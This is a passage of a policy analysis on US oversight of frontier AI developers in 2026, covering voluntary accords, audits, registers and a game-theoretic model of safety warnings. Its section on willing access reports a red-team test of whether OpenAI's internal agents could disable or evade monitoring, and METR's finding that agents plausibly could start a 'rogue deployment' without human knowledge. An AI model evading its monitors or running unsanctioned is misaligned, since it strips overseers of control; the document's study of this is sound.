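A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve private companies' releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government does so in practice. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further and says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" overstates the well-documented cases, which are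 a forced withdrawal of two models and a delay that OpenAI accepted on request.

But those cases are enough to change a developer's calculation. Suppose joining the scheme would delay a launch and cost a company $50 million, while the government's goodwill is worth $20 million. On those figures alone, the company would stay out. If it also thinks staying out carries a one-in-five chance of a ban costing $300 million, refusing costs it $60 million on average, so it joins. An official can't tell from the number of participants whether they joined for the benefits or because they feared a ban.

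No law requires developers to get approval before a release, so the scheme is not strictly licensing. But it stopped being purely incentive-based once the government showed that it could pull a model off the market under another law.

The secrecy of the administration's framework for testing models makes this worse. The administration finished the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, says in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

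A developer that doesn't know the terms of a voluntary scheme can't be sure that cooperating will protect it. By June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry missed the Biden-era regulation, which was compulsory but public. An unpredictable voluntary scheme may therefore give developers more reason to keep a model internal than a modest legal duty would, although nobody has shown that a company has done so for this reason.

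### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked. A committee of the company's board would receive all the reports and make sure problems were fixed.

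The accord covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never sells, which New York's register may not cover. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates at first. The companies agreed to some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

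A company that misses these dates breaks a promise to the president but does not break the law. It can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn little unless the company publishes the findings.

How much auditors find will depend on their access. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two. A company that hires an auditor could therefore still hide a model. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, because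 an auditor that depends on a client's fees may hesitate to criticise that client.

### What willing access can reveal

OpenAI uses a system to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, each sent one person to test that system for three weeks in July and August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the test in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They could see OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

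They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI could have stated on a registration form what share of its agents' work it monitored, but testing whether agents could defeat the monitoring required people with access to the code.

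The exercise covered one system at one company, as it stood on July 21. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR has not verified the fixes. METR could do so only if OpenAI gave it access again.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though no law required them to. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission.

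### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause because it had come to think that one careful developer stopping alone could leave the field to less careful ones. The change carried no legal penalty. In November, according to The Next Web, the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, so it did some harm to the company's reputation.

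ARI sees developers' ability to revise their commitments whenever they like as the central weakness of self-regulation. The government can also withdraw compulsory rules, as it did with President Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025, but it has to withdraw them for everyone. A company can drop its own promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

A reward can make a company's promise more durable if the company would lose the reward by withdrawing. For example, an insurer could raise the premium of a developer that ends its audits, and an agency could decline to renew that developer's contract. No comparable payment depended on Anthropic keeping its pledge to pause.

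### When a warning helps a rival

Rewards for reporting can also backfire. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had built a model this capable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes what happens when the same warning reaches both groups.

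In his model, a lab finds proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders act and the risk of an accident falls. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research, which raises the risk again. The warning proves the danger without revealing how advanced the lab is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs, so the rival can infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced.

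A lab that is ahead loses more if its rival speeds up. If the benefit of warning is b, the loss from a faster rival is K, the chance that the rival speeds up is x, and the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and C, then the share of labs that warn is

(b − Kx)/C.

In Ding's numerical example, b is 4, C is 12, and K is 3 for advanced labs and 1 for others. Seventy percent of the labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance the warning came from an advanced lab.

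| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Share of warnings from advanced labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% |
| 61% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% |

If the rival never reacted, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would gain by reacting. If it always reacted, so many advanced labs would stay silent that reacting would no longer be worthwhile. The two sides settle where 61 percent of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between reacting and not reacting. Advanced labs then withhold warnings more often than other labs, even though their evidence of danger is just as good.

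If the government rewards labs for warning, raising b from 4 to 7, advanced labs warn 33 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a faster rival raises it by 4. A typical warning therefore raises the risk by 1 point, whereas with the smaller reward it lowered the risk by about 0.6 points.

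An official who looked only at the warnings would think the policy had worked. There would be 80 percent more warnings, all of them true, and the share from advanced labs would have risen only from 60 to 61 percent.

A small reward reduces accidents in Ding's example, because a lab ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely without one. Safe harbours and good publicity count as rewards in the model, so they too can do harm if they are too large.

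The numbers are invented, and there is little evidence that labs behave this way. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's April warning as "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving security experts early access. Ding says it is impossible to tell from the public record whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic published test results with the warning, so competitors could see some of its progress directly. OpenAI says it began work on a famous problem about fluid flow within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is better evidence that labs respond to news of each other's progress, though the news was not a safety warning.

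### What a confidential channel changes

Ding then lets labs send their findings to defenders in secret. In his example, the secret channel reaches fewer defenders, so a secret report lowers the risk of an accident by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab that uses it gives up 0.25 but avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if a public warning spurred its rival. It therefore goes public only if the chance of spurring the rival is at most 0.25/3, or about 8 percent.

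The secret channel lowers the chance that the rival reacts to each public warning from 61 to 8 percent. If the rival reacted more often, every advanced lab would switch to the secret channel, public warnings would come only from labs that were not ahead, and the rival would have nothing to chase. Labs report 32 percent of their dangerous findings, up from 21 percent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. This works only if the channel stays secret, because reports that leaked to competitors would have the same drawback as public warnings.

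The same reasoning applies to compulsory disclosure. If a law made labs publish every dangerous finding, 70 percent of the warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would always speed up. With Ding's numbers, the risk of an accident would rise from 3.6 to 3.8 percent. If labs had to send the same findings through the narrower secret channel, the risk would fall to 3.2 percent. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep compulsory, confidential records of labs' tests, which would show what the voluntary warnings leave out.

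### Comparing the three approaches

| | Registration | Licensing | Incentive-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every developer above the threshold | Every developer that wants to do what needs approval | Developers that choose to join |
| What outsiders see | Names, owners and whatever else the form asks for | Tests and plans for the models that developers submit | Possibly code, staff and internal models, within limits the developer accepts |
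| What happens to refusers | They risk a fine | They may not go ahead, and risk a penalty if they do | They lose the reward |
| Pull towards hiding | Weak if filing brings few other duties | Strong for developers that expect a refusal | Weak, but developers may keep back their worst problems |
| Cost | Low for both sides, apart from the search for missing names | High, because officials need experts and developers wait for decisions | The reward, plus skilled auditors for every company that joins |

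The comparison assumes that each scheme works as its rules describe. The American arrangement since June falls between the last two columns, because developers joined a voluntary scheme knowing that the government could block a release. The three bills in Congress would give officials that power openly.

Incentive-based monitoring also has the widest range of outcomes. METR's two testers learned things about OpenAI that no register would have contained, but a company could satisfy the September accord with a shallow audit that nobody outside its board reads.

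### A light register with rewards for access

A government could combine a compulsory register with rewards for developers that grant deeper access. The register would have to list models as well as companies, since outsiders can already work out which companies have enough computers to train a frontier model. A developer would file when its main training run began, whether or not it planned to sell the model. It would state the model's approximate size and intended use and name the person responsible, and officials would keep the entry confidential.

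The register should leave out training methods. In the earlier example of an internal model, the risk that those methods would leak made up most of the $22 million cost of filing, and the developer filed only if the chance of detection was above 7.3 percent. If a shorter form cut the cost to $3 million, a 1 percent chance of detection would be enough to make the developer file.

Under incentive-based monitoring, developers that admitted outside testers or made confidential reports would receive cheaper insurance, preference in government contracts or reduced penalties, and would lose these benefits if they stopped. Ding's model suggests rewarding access and confidential reports, but rewarding public warnings only sparingly.

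The register would make the voluntary part easier to judge. If a company lists five models and its auditor has examined three, officials know which two have not been audited. Without the list, they might assume the auditor had examined every model.

Auditors could also catch developers that leave models off the list, but only if the auditors are allowed to tell the government. A developer with something to hide would then refuse the audit, and the most dangerous company might get the least scrutiny. Officials could sensibly respond by inspecting developers that refuse, but the scheme would then rely on a threat instead of a reward.

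ARI thinks a scheme like this would require too little. Its blueprint would bind a handful of large developers to federal safety standards. Government examiners would check each developer, and the developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far AI is automating their research. Developers could not opt out, so the blueprint would cover companies that would otherwise refuse. But it would place a much heavier burden on everyone and give developers more reason to hide or leave than a short form does.

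Both approaches depend on developers believing that officials will use the register only for its stated purpose. After June they have some reason to doubt this, because the government promised not to require approval and then blocked two models within a fortnight. A statute could limit how officials use the entries and specify when they may halt a model. ARI proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

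Combining registration with incentive-based monitoring is weakest against a company that registers a dangerous internal model but turns down every reward and refuses outside access. Officials would know the model existed and whom to contact, but they would still need legal authority to inspect it.
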